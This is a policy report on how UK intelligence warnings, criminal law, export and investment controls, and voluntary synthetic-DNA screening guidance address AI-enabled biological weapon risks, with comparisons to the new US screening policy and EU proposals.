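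In October, McCallum said that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said that this had not happened yet, but that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

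Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons at King's College London, told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by Constantin, that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers for everyone else. Her view is compatible with MI5's, since MI5's job includes worrying about unlikely attacks that would be terrible. But if she is right, spying on state programmes matters more than catching novices.

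On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was talking about AI that could soon improve itself without human direction, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*, and about a recent cyberattack on the benefits system, not about biology.

*UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Burnham cited an AISI warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it. AISI's directors had written to him only days before, so technical advice from the institute can evidently reach the prime minister within days.

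Burnham's testimony also showed how quickly a tentative judgement can be presented as fact. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" the use of AI. If a prime minister called an outbreak an attack before scientists were sure, the consequences could be much worse.

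In a speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December, which the government published in full, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said that MI6 was tracking potentially catastrophic risks, including the possibility that AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that she was referring to use by rogue actors. Her list of risks also covered infrastructure and cryptography, and she gave no example of anyone trying to use AI to obtain such weapons.

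*MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release, and called for crisis hotlines with China. She also pointed out that AISI receives 0.004% of the world's spending on AI. Spy chiefs rarely argue in public for how a technology should be tested, and doing so makes the agencies participants in the policy debate as well as suppliers of information to it.

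### A real case: the Southport Inquiry

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport with a knife and killed three girls. Police searching his home found a biological toxin he had made from plant material but had not used in the attack. He later pleaded guilty to producing it. AI is not known to have played any part.

Between 2019 and 2021, people referred him three times to Prevent, the government's programme for diverting people from terrorism, and officials closed the case each time. The referrals concerned his interest in violence, not toxins. The cases therefore ended before national analysts or ministers would normally have seen them.

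The government set up a public inquiry, which published its first report in 2026. In July, nearly two years after the attack, the UK government promised to review the availability of plant sources of lethal toxins and, in line with the inquiry's recommendations, to consider whether regulation would be feasible and proportionate. It listed this among its ambitions for the next 12 months. If the review took the full 12 months, it would finish almost three years after the attack, and any law would come later.

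Ministers have good reason to be careful, because a clumsy rule could burden gardeners and plant sellers while doing little to stop a determined person. In this case, the subject was added to a list of government commitments because police found a toxin after a notorious crime, and an inquiry then made recommendations that ministers had to answer in public. The agencies may have warned about plant toxins long before, but if so, the government had not published a commitment to review them.

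### A hypothetical case: a worrying test result

In this hypothetical example, AISI tests an unreleased American model in early 2027 and finds that novices who use it complete a demanding laboratory task three times as often as novices with only the internet. The company plans to launch the model in three weeks.

AISI would report the study's results to the company and to officials in the Cabinet Office. The company might object that the study was small or that the final safeguards were not yet in place, and either objection could be fair. Dstl would then have to judge whether the task resembled a real obstacle to making a weapon or was just difficult.

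The agencies would provide an estimate that AISI lacks of how many people might try. Suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. That gives 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every 50 years. If the model triples each person's chance, that rises to 0.06, or about one every 17 years.

The trouble is that nobody knows the number of people very well. The table uses the same invented chances of success.

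| Serious attempts a year | Expected gap between successes without the model | Expected gap with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 years | 167 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 17 years |
| 200 | 5 years | 20 months |

A minister might reasonably accept the launch in the first row but would want to stop it in the third, even though the test result is the same in both. A real calculation would be harder, since the model might also encourage more people to attempt an attack, and attacks differ enormously in how much harm they do. The company probably couldn't see the secret intelligence that made its model look so dangerous, and might think ministers were overreacting.

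Louise Haigh and Kanishka Narayan would be the obvious ministers to brief. Jade Leung, who works for both AISI and the AI Taskforce, could offer a quicker route to Burnham. The ministers could ask the company to delay the launch or strengthen its safeguards, and ask Washington to press it too. They could warn the police, UKHSA and DNA suppliers. They could also go public, which would embarrass the company but might tell malicious people which model to try.

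Ministers could not order the company to wait, and passing a bill would take much longer than three weeks. With no published threshold, they would also have to argue about what level of danger was unacceptable while the launch date approached. In this example, the information could reach the top of government in good time and still not change what the company did.

### Does intelligence drive legislation?

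The public record suggests that secret warnings are not the main cause of new laws. If they were, laws would tend to follow changes in the threat. But governments have said for years that hostile actors might seek biological weapons, and a warning that stays much the same can't explain why they introduce a law in one year and not another.

Incidents explain the timing of legislation better than intelligence does. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters in the United States that autumn, Parliament took about a month to pass the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, part of which tightened security at British laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Intelligence no doubt helped ministers decide what to put in the bill, but they moved quickly because of the attacks.

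Inquiries work more slowly. The 2017 Manchester Arena bombing led to a public inquiry, a long campaign by the mother of one victim and eventually, in 2025, an Act that requires many venues to prepare for terrorism. Because an inquiry publishes its recommendations, people outside government can keep asking ministers about them, which they can't do with a secret assessment.

Industry's influence is harder to judge because companies disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing of AI models, including for biological weapons risks. The Star reports that the ministers' August plans came amid growing warnings from technology and science companies. Other companies would rather avoid new rules, and the government also wants its engineering biology industry to grow. Industry pressure therefore helps explain why ministers are considering the issue,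 but not what they will decide.

The government's standard explanation is a lack of parliamentary time. In July it promised to look at options for legislating on dual-use risks from AI "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Ministers said much the same about the AI principles in 2023. Parliamentary time is limited, but the 2001 Act shows that a government can find it when it wants to, so the phrase mostly means that other bills have priority.

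Relations with the United States now seem to matter most for frontier models. On 6 December, the day after Metreweli's speech, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI. He rejected a legal duty to test these models before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

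Metreweli had asked for testing to become normal practice, not for a British statute, so Reynolds did not strictly contradict her when he refused a law. But he had heard the same warnings that week as everyone else, and he gave access as his reason, not doubt about the danger. AISI's position makes this more awkward, because the early access that helps the government discover threats also gives it a reason not to legislate against them.

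Intelligence probably has more influence on decisions that don't need a bill. In the year to July 2026, Britain spent over £5 million on reducing biological and other weapons threats in 52 countries and set up a G7 working group on biological weapons. It also presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Britain and four European countries analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, concluded that Russia had poisoned him with a toxin, and took the finding to two treaty bodies. In that case, the government has published a clear link between the evidence and its diplomatic response.

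Secrecy makes it easier to see where intelligence failed to influence ministers than where it succeeded. Inquiries and interviews are public, while a classified paper that persuaded a minister to drop or add a clause would leave no public trace for decades. The public record can show that intelligence has not been enough to produce a law on AI and biology, but not how much weaker the existing measures would have been without it.

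## What existing law forbids and where it stops

British ministers have no power to stop a company launching a model, but much of what an attacker might do with one has been a crime for decades. The main offences don't mention AI, and they apply whether someone got their information from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type or in an amount that no peaceful purpose can justify. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

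The Act covers any biological agent, and any toxin "whatever its origin or method of production". It has no list of banned microbes, so it would apply to a new virus designed by an AI tool. Whether possession is lawful depends on the purpose and the amount, so a vaccine laboratory can lawfully hold a pathogen that a private individual would go to prison for holding.

Parliament widened the Act in 2001 to make it an offence to transfer an agent or toxin to someone who is likely to use it for harm, if the person transferring it "knows or has reason to believe" this. The Act's offences apply to British citizens and companies anywhere in the world. When a company commits one, directors who connived at it or whose negligence led to it are also guilty.

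Prosecutors charged the Southport attacker under the Biological Weapons Act 1974 over the ricin found in his home. They did not have to show that he had used the ricin or had a political motive.

### Listed pathogens and toxins

Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates legitimate laboratories. The occupier of any premises must notify the Home Office before keeping or using a pathogen or toxin on the Act's list there. The British Pharmacological Society's *Legal obligations for laboratories* adds that sites must meet police security standards before they obtain the material.

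The police can then demand a list of everyone with access, order better security and, with two working days' notice, inspect the laboratory's security. New staff must normally wait 30 days for access, which gives the police time to check them. The Home Secretary can order a laboratory to dispose of badly secured material, or to keep a named person away from it on national security grounds.

These duties apply even if nobody intends any harm, but only to substances on the list. Making a newly designed virus as a weapon might therefore be illegal under the 1974 Act without triggering any duty to notify under Part 7. Ministers can add a substance to the list if they are satisfied that terrorists could use it to endanger life or seriously harm health, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the change. The list also covers some DNA, because a note to Schedule 5 of the 2001 Act extends each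 toxin's listing to any genetic sequence that codes for it.

Separate rules on genetically modified organisms require laboratories to assess the risks of their work and to notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using a site for it. These rules help prevent accidents, but someone secretly planning an attack would not send the notice.

### Information useful to a terrorist

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". Since 2019 it has also been an offence to view a document containing such information online. Anyone with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act lists journalism and academic research as examples.

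A person can commit this offence without planning an attack. The Southport attacker also pleaded guilty to it for possessing a terrorist training manual, even though the authorities did not classify his attack as terrorism.

Courts have held that section 58 covers only information that is by its nature designed to give practical help to a terrorist. A train timetable doesn't count, even if a bomber would find it useful, and an ordinary microbiology manual probably doesn't either. Much of the biology that a chatbot could explain to an attacker is also standard teaching material, so section 58 is poorly suited to it.

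### Exports and company takeovers

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Someone in Britain may need a licence to email controlled technical information abroad, or to put it on a server for a colleague overseas. The control lists include certain pathogens, toxins, genetic material and laboratory equipment, together with the technology needed to develop or produce them. Exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know the recipient wants it for a biological weapon. There are exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain.

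The Export Control Joint Unit, which issues the licences, is now part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), according to the department's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). An updated version of the notice, reposted by the website Mr. Sanctions (2026), announced changes due to take effect on 1 December, some of which follow a 2025 review by the Australia Group. The notice mentions semiconductor equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials among the technologies affected, but not biological AI tools.

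Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking a large enough stake in a British company in any of 17 sectors, including AI and synthetic biology. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of the shares or votes. The regulations that define the sectors, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), include basic research, development, production and supporting services under synthetic biology.

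In March 2026 ministers decided to narrow the definition of the AI sector to cover mostly companies that create or modify AI systems, rather than those that only use them. Most of the 13 responses on synthetic biology called that sector's definition too long, complex or broad, but ministers kept it. They argued in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) that simplifying it further would leave gaps and that it produced few notifications.

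The government cleared 95.6% of the deal notifications it reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Ministers can also examine purchases of assets such as software, although buyers don't have to report these. The Act doesn't apply to someone who hires a company's scientists, buys its products as an ordinary customer or downloads its free model.

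| Law | Maximum prison sentence | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Life | Police and prosecutors; the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution in England and Wales |
| Part 7 of the 2001 Act | 5 years | Home Office and police |
| Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 | 15 years | Police and prosecutors; the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent in England and Wales |
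| Export controls | 10 years | DBIST issues licences; HM Revenue and Customs enforces |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | 5 years | DBIST, since the Investment Security Unit moved there |
| Rules on genetically modified organisms | 2 years | Health and Safety Executive, in Great Britain |

### A person who plans an attack with a chatbot

If a man asks a chatbot how to obtain and release a pathogen, and the police find out before he has bought anything, whether he has committed a serious offence may depend on his motive.

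If he wants to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, he is clearly liable under terrorism law. Jonathan Hall (2025), then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined how that law applies to generative AI in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. He concluded that using AI with intent to commit a terrorist act counts as preparing for terrorism, an offence under the Terrorism Act 2006 with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Possessing the computer for a terrorist purpose would be another offence. The man's conversation with the chatbot could be strong evidence of his intent.

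If someone planning an attack alone with a chatbot wants to kill people with no cause in mind, the preparation offence doesn't apply. They can't be guilty of conspiracy either, because that takes at least two people and, as Hall points out, a chatbot isn't a person. A criminal attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and asking questions probably isn't enough. Section 58 might apply if they saved real attack instructions, but Hall doubts that it covers every exchange with a chatbot.

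That leaves the 1974 Act, which applies whatever his motive. He would be guilty as soon as he acquired an agent he had no peaceful reason to have. It is less clear whether designing one on a computer would count as "developing" it. The Act refers to an agent "of a type and in a quantity", which suggests a physical substance. But Parliament listed "develop" separately from "produce", so it presumably meant to cover some work before production. No British court seems to have decided the point, and it will matter more as biological AI tools improve.

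Hall (2026) expects Parliament to address the wider problem of people who are fixated on violence but have no ideology, and wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that proposals for legislation outside terrorism law seemed inevitable.

### The company whose model helped

The company that runs the chatbot is probably not liable. It has not made or transferred a biological agent, and the rule on negligent directors applies only if the company itself has committed an offence under the 1974 Act. The leading developers are also mostly American, and the Act covers conduct abroad only by British people and companies.

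The company might still be liable for helping someone else to commit a crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime if you intend to assist it or, for many crimes, if you believe it will happen. For the crime of preparing for terrorism, belief is not enough. Knowing that some unidentified user may misuse a model falls far short of intending to help this attacker.

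Hall also considered whether a developer could be guilty for failing to act. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they have created, such as a fire started by a cigarette they dropped. Hall thought it "highly doubtful" that this duty would apply to the creator of a generative AI model, because no court had extended it to someone who merely makes it easier to produce content. He compared the developer to a company that sells word processing software.

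The comparison with a word processor works better for propaganda, which Hall was discussing at that point, than for biology, because a chatbot might be able to explain why an experiment failed and a word processor can't. A court could still reach the same conclusion, since a general model has many good uses, but the analogy alone isn't a strong reason for it.

Prosecutors would have a much better case under the 2007 Act if the company's staff believed that a particular user was making a biological weapon and let him carry on. They would still have to prove what somebody senior enough to represent the company believed, and the company could argue that it had acted reasonably. Anthropic banned the accounts in the five cases it disclosed in September, which would make such a prosecution very unlikely. Victims could also sue for negligence, but how much care a developer owes to strangers whom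 a user harms is also unsettled.

### A supplier that doesn't check its customer

In the third case, a British company makes a worrying DNA sequence and sends it to a customer without checking who they are. If the customer wants it for a weapon, they are probably liable under the 1974 Act or for attempting to break it. Whether the company is also liable depends on two phrases in the Act.

The transfer offence in the 1974 Act covers a "biological agent or toxin". A whole virus is plainly an agent, but a piece of DNA that can't infect anyone might not be. The 2001 Act avoids this problem for listed toxins by including the sequences that code for them, but that definition applies only to the list, not to the 1974 Act.

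Prosecutors would also have to show that the supplier knew, or had "reason to believe", that somebody was likely to use the DNA for harm. An alarming sequence ordered by a customer with no laboratory might give the supplier such a reason. But a supplier that checks neither the sequence nor the customer can say that it had no reason to suspect anything. A company that spots a warning sign and ships the order anyway is therefore easier to prosecute than one that never checks, which gives suppliers a reason not to screen orders even though the government wants them to.

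Part 7 contains no general duty for a supplier to check its customers. If the sequence codes for a listed toxin, the supplier and the customer may each have to notify the Home Office that they keep the material, unless an exemption applies. Export controls would also require a licence if the customer was abroad and the DNA was on the control list. No general law yet requires screening of domestic orders, and the October 2024 guidance is voluntary.

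### A researcher who publishes a biological AI tool

A university researcher who releases a powerful open-weight tool for designing proteins or genomes has probably done nothing illegal, even if someone else later uses it to design a weapon. Software is not a biological agent, so neither the 1974 Act nor Part 7 applies. The researcher does not intend to help an attacker, and section 58 has a defence for academic research. The 2021 Act doesn't apply either, because nobody has bought a company.

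A tool that the researcher adapts for attacks is legally very different from a general design tool with obvious medical uses. Hall concluded that a model specially adapted to provide information for planning terrorist attacks could itself count as illegal information under section 58. Someone who released such a model to help terrorists would commit several more offences.

Export control is the main uncertainty. A researcher who uploads a model for anyone to download makes it available abroad, and might need a licence if it contained controlled technology. Information already in the public domain is exempt, but it is debatable whether the exemption covers the upload that first makes the information public.

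A Dutch court considered a similar problem after the government required a virologist, Ron Fouchier, in 2012 to obtain an export licence before publishing research on bird flu. In 2013 the court agreed that he had needed one and read the exemptions narrowly. An appeal court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds, leaving the main question open. British courts wouldn't have to follow the Dutch ruling, but it concerned the EU regulation on which Britain's dual-use controls are still based.

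Even if the public domain exemption didn't apply, officials would have to show that the controls covered the tool. Model weights are long tables of numbers, and it isn't obvious when they count as the technology needed to produce a particular listed pathogen. That might depend on what the model could generate, which the researcher may not know before releasing it.

### Why capability is harder to regulate

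The law deals most easily with people who intend harm, possess a weapon or work with listed materials, but it has much less effect on those who supply a capability before anyone knows who will misuse it.

Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, and for good reason. A law that punished people for every foreseeable misuse of their work would catch textbook authors and most biologists. But the requirement also means the criminal law can do little about the person best placed to prevent the harm, who may be a developer with no bad intentions.

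British law sometimes imposes duties on innocent people. Part 7 requires laboratories to secure their pathogens, and the 2025 Act that followed the Manchester Arena bombing will require venues to prepare for attacks. Hall argued in his 2026 report that the venue law shifts a burden from the police and suspected terrorists to the public, and he was not convinced that this could be justified. An AI developer could bear such a burden more easily than a village hall, but his objection would be stronger for a small academic team that publishes a free tool.

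The Online Safety Act 2023 is the closest existing source of duties, but Hall notes that it applies to providers of online services, not to the people who create the models. He knew of no legal duties on creators and wrote that any new ones would be a matter for future legislation.

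## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design made with AI is only a string of letters until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA. Most laboratories buy these molecules, called nucleic acids, from companies that make them to order. The supplier can therefore check both the sequence and the customer before making anything.

Order screening works the same way whichever AI model the designer used. Even someone who runs an open-weight tool on a private computer still needs a way to make the design. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives another reason to screen orders, which is that synthetic nucleic acids, unlike most laboratory supplies, allow a person with the right skills to make a pathogen without first obtaining a live sample.

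Screening doesn't cover every route to a weapon. The Southport attacker made his toxin from plant material, so a DNA supplier would have had nothing to check. Suppliers also can't refuse every order for sequences connected with dangerous microbes, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests legitimately order them. Suppliers must pick out the few orders that deserve a closer look and then decide whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

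### The 2024 guidance, step by step

DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on 8 October 2024. It covers everyone in the UK who makes, sells, resells or uses synthetic nucleic acids, and the manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own.

If a small vaccine company orders a gene from a British supplier, the supplier should first check who the customer is. It should collect a name and address, the name of someone authorised to buy DNA for the company, and a statement of what the DNA is for. It should also ask for at least one further piece of evidence, such as a VAT number, a list of scientific publications or the name of the company's biosafety officer. If the company orders again, the supplier can reuse this information, but should ask the company to update it at least every 18 months.

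The supplier should then check the sequence of, at a minimum, every order of 50 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) or more. This threshold is low, since a typical gene has a thousand letters or more. DSIT also encouraged suppliers to look at a customer's orders together, including any shorter pieces.

The recommended method, "best match", uses software to find the known sequence closest to each stretch of 50 nucleotides. The software does the same for the protein that the DNA would produce, in stretches of 16 amino acids (encoded by 48 nucleotides). If the closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on one of several British control lists, the stretch is a "sequence of concern", unless an organism that isn't on those lists has the same sequence. This exception prevents many false alarms, because related organisms share a great deal of harmless DNA. Suppliers may use another method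 if they judge it to be better.

A sequence of concern is a reason to ask questions, and the vaccine company may have a perfectly good answer. What it has to show depends on the sequence:

- If the 2001 Act lists the pathogen or toxin, the supplier should see proof that the customer has notified the Home Office.
- For certain animal pathogens, it should see a licence from the Health and Safety Executive.
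- For anything else that worries it, the supplier should find out what the customer plans to do and whether the plan makes sense.

DSIT's warning signs include a buyer who can't plausibly explain the purpose of the order, won't prove their identity or insists on an unusual way to pay. A supplier that notices such a sign should ask more questions. If the answers don't resolve its concerns, it should refuse the order and report it to a dedicated Metropolitan Police address.

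Suppliers should keep customers' details for at least three years. For sequences of concern, they should also keep the screening results, any follow-up questions and the reasons for the final decision, even if they approved the order. Investigators could consult these records after an outbreak, but might find none more than three years old.

Benchtop machines need separate treatment because a laboratory that owns one doesn't have to send its sequences to a supplier. DSIT therefore asked manufacturers to build machines that screen each sequence and confirm that the user is authorised. It also asked them to sell machines able to make sequences of concern only to verified customers, and to track any machine that changes hands. If a machine needs chemicals that only its manufacturer sells, the manufacturer should also check who buys them.

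### What "voluntary" means here

Suppliers have no legal duty to follow the guidance. They don't have to register, no inspector examines their software, and no official body certifies that they screen orders. DSIT asked suppliers that follow the guidance to say so on their websites, but did not set up a way to verify these claims.

DSIT used the word "must" in places, including where it describes a supplier asking for proof that a customer has notified the Home Office, but the 2001 Act does not require suppliers to ask for it.

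Many suppliers screened orders before the British government asked them to. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have long promised to check both sequences and customers. But the companies that join such a group are probably the more careful ones, and the guidance matters most for those that don't join.

### The missing uptake figures

DSIT commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to find out how many organisations were following the guidance. The researchers used a 20-minute online questionnaire to ask British suppliers and users about their current practice and what helped or discouraged screening. The survey closed on 30 January 2026.

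RAND Europe promised respondents that DSIT would not see individual answers and that admitting to little or no screening would have no bad consequences. This was sensible, because a company that feared punishment would either lie or not reply, but it also means the government can't use the survey to identify which suppliers to worry about. People who take screening seriously are probably more willing to spend 20 minutes describing it, so the results may overstate how common screening is.

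In July 2026 the UK government reported that it had done the survey and would use the findings to update its approach. It gave no figures, and neither it nor RAND Europe appears to have published any since, so outsiders can't tell whether the guidance changed anything. A single percentage for the whole sector would help them judge this without exposing any company or helping an attacker.

A survey can measure how many suppliers say they screen orders, but a realistic test is needed to find out whether they would catch a dangerous one.

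### What screening is worth

In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of screening for the UK. In *Competitive Compliance*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a UK-focused analysis that found screening produces about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States.

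The benefit in a calculation like this is the harm from attacks or accidents that screening would prevent. To estimate it, an analyst multiplies the likelihood of a disaster without screening, the damage it would do, and the share of such disasters that screening would prevent. Nobody has good data on the likelihood or the share prevented.

A ratio of 3.5 leaves some room for error, but not much for an estimate about rare catastrophes. If the true benefit is less than about 29% of the estimate, screening costs more than it saves. The table illustrates this with invented figures, chosen so that the first row gives the published ratio. It assumes that screening costs the country £1 million a year and that an attack would do £100 billion of damage.

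| Yearly chance of an attack without screening | Share of attacks that screening prevents | Benefit per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% | £3.50 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 35% | £17.50 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 35% | 70p |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 50p |

A reasonable person could hold the beliefs in any of the four rows. AI makes it harder to choose between them because it could raise one of the numbers and lower another. Screening becomes more valuable if AI leads more people to attempt an attack or makes them more likely to succeed, but less valuable if AI makes dangerous orders harder to recognise, because screening then prevents a smaller share of attacks.

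The £3.50 figure is better read as an argument that screening is plausibly good value than as a measurement. Supporters can reasonably reply that screening has small, fairly certain costs and could prevent enormous losses. People insure their homes on the same reasoning, without knowing exactly how likely a fire is.

The Centre was also more involved in the policy than an outside auditor would be. Nelson and Rose report that it ran a workshop for DSIT on obstacles to screening in October 2023, a year before the guidance appeared. This involvement doesn't make its estimate wrong, but ministers would benefit from having government economists repeat the calculation.

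The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.5 is also hard to use as an argument for a law, because it measures the value of screening and some suppliers already screen. A law would add only the benefits of making the other suppliers screen and improving poor checks. It would also add less cost, since careful suppliers already pay for screening. The ratio for a law could therefore be higher or lower than 3.5. It might well be higher, because a determined attacker would be more interested in suppliers that don't screen.

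In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its assessment of the analysis. Lord Vallance's reply of 11 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave none. He agreed that synthetic nucleic acids were "a core building block of the UK's bioeconomy" and gave this as the reason for publishing voluntary guidance. He did not comment on the £3.50 or say whether the guidance should become law.

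### From guidance towards a law

The government has gradually become more worried. In a policy paper that explained why it had chosen voluntary guidance, the UK Government wrote that wider access to synthetic nucleic acid "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". By July 2026 it was describing the risks from AI, cheaper synthesis and automated laboratories as significant. (The second statement covers more technologies than the first, so the change in wording may exaggerate the change of mind.)

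In July the UK government also said it aimed to decide within 12 months whether to put the screening guidance on a statutory footing. DSIT was in charge of the work then, and DBIST probably is now.

The strongest sign that the law might change came in August, in the Bloomberg report that The Star carried. One person familiar with ministers' plans described an option to amend existing laws so that laboratories that make DNA would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The government's spokesperson did not confirm this, but said "we are not standing still" and pointed out that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance.

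The article did not name the laws that ministers might amend. Part 7 of the 2001 Act looks like a natural place for a duty to screen, because it already lists dangerous sequences and gives the police a role. Imposing that duty on suppliers would probably need an Act of Parliament, but the amendment could be short and might fit into a wider security bill.

The present law gives suppliers an incentive not to check orders, because they are safer not knowing what the orders contain. A duty to screen would also remove that incentive.

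Ministers had not announced a decision by early December 2026. That month Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on frontier AI, arguing that such a law might lead to Britain losing access to American models. This argument would be weak against a screening law, because the United States has already gone further than Britain on DNA screening.

### The American policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October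 2027.

The UK and the US started with screening procedures that *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes as similar, with some differences in detail. The main difference now is in enforcement.

| | British guidance, October 2024 | American policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
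| Shortest order to screen | 50 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| How long to keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Unresolved suspicions | Refuse the order and tell the police | Report to federal authorities |
| Benchtop machines | Should include screening | Must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Official testing | None | A federal standards agency tests screening software and suppliers |
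| Penalties | None | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |

In the United States, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy. Britain could copy this approach without passing an Act, because much British research also depends on public money. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, has already updated its statement on research that someone could misuse. It could require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

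Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals in the United States can still buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. NTI wants Congress to close this gap, and both chambers have bipartisan bills on the subject. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial testing.

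Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, announced an open letter calling for a law (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA makers' signatures are more persuasive than the AI executives', because the law would regulate DNA makers and place little burden on AI companies. However, DNA makers that already screen have a commercial interest in a law that would make cheaper rivals do the same.

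### Europe, and the limits of a national rule

The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would impose EU-wide duties on suppliers, but it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree to it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares voluntary guidance, conditions on funding and a mandatory rule for the whole EU. British ministers face roughly the same choices. Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit that campaigns for screening, commissioned the study.

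British and EU officials have discussed screening in a technical exchange. Britain has good reason to want compatible rules, because suppliers that sell across Europe would rather run one set of checks than two.

A law in one country leaves two gaps. If Britain regulated only companies based in Britain, British customers could still order synthetic DNA from abroad. And British law could not prevent a foreign supplier from helping someone in another country make a contagious pathogen, which might cause an outbreak that reaches Britain.

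Ministers could narrow the first gap in two ways. They could apply the rule to any supplier that sells to British customers, as the Cotton bill would for suppliers that sell to American customers, although a foreign company with no staff or property in Britain would be hard to punish. They could also require British buyers to use suppliers that screen orders, which would be easier to enforce against universities and companies than against a person who already intends to break the law.

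Closing the second gap requires other countries to act. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* sorts countries into those with binding rules, those that rely mostly on guidance or voluntary standards, and those with neither. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. DSIT welcomed that standard in its guidance, so a British law could build on it instead of creating another set of requirements.

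Commercial pressure may do more than diplomacy to extend screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. A British supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will presumably need certification. By late 2027 it could face stricter requirements for its American orders than for its British ones. Suppliers that never sell to America, which may need the pressure most, would face much less of it.

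### Small firms, privacy and cost

Screening an order seems to cost little. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy. At that rate, a supplier with 10,000 such orders a year would pay £9,500. Free, open-source software is available for checking sequences.

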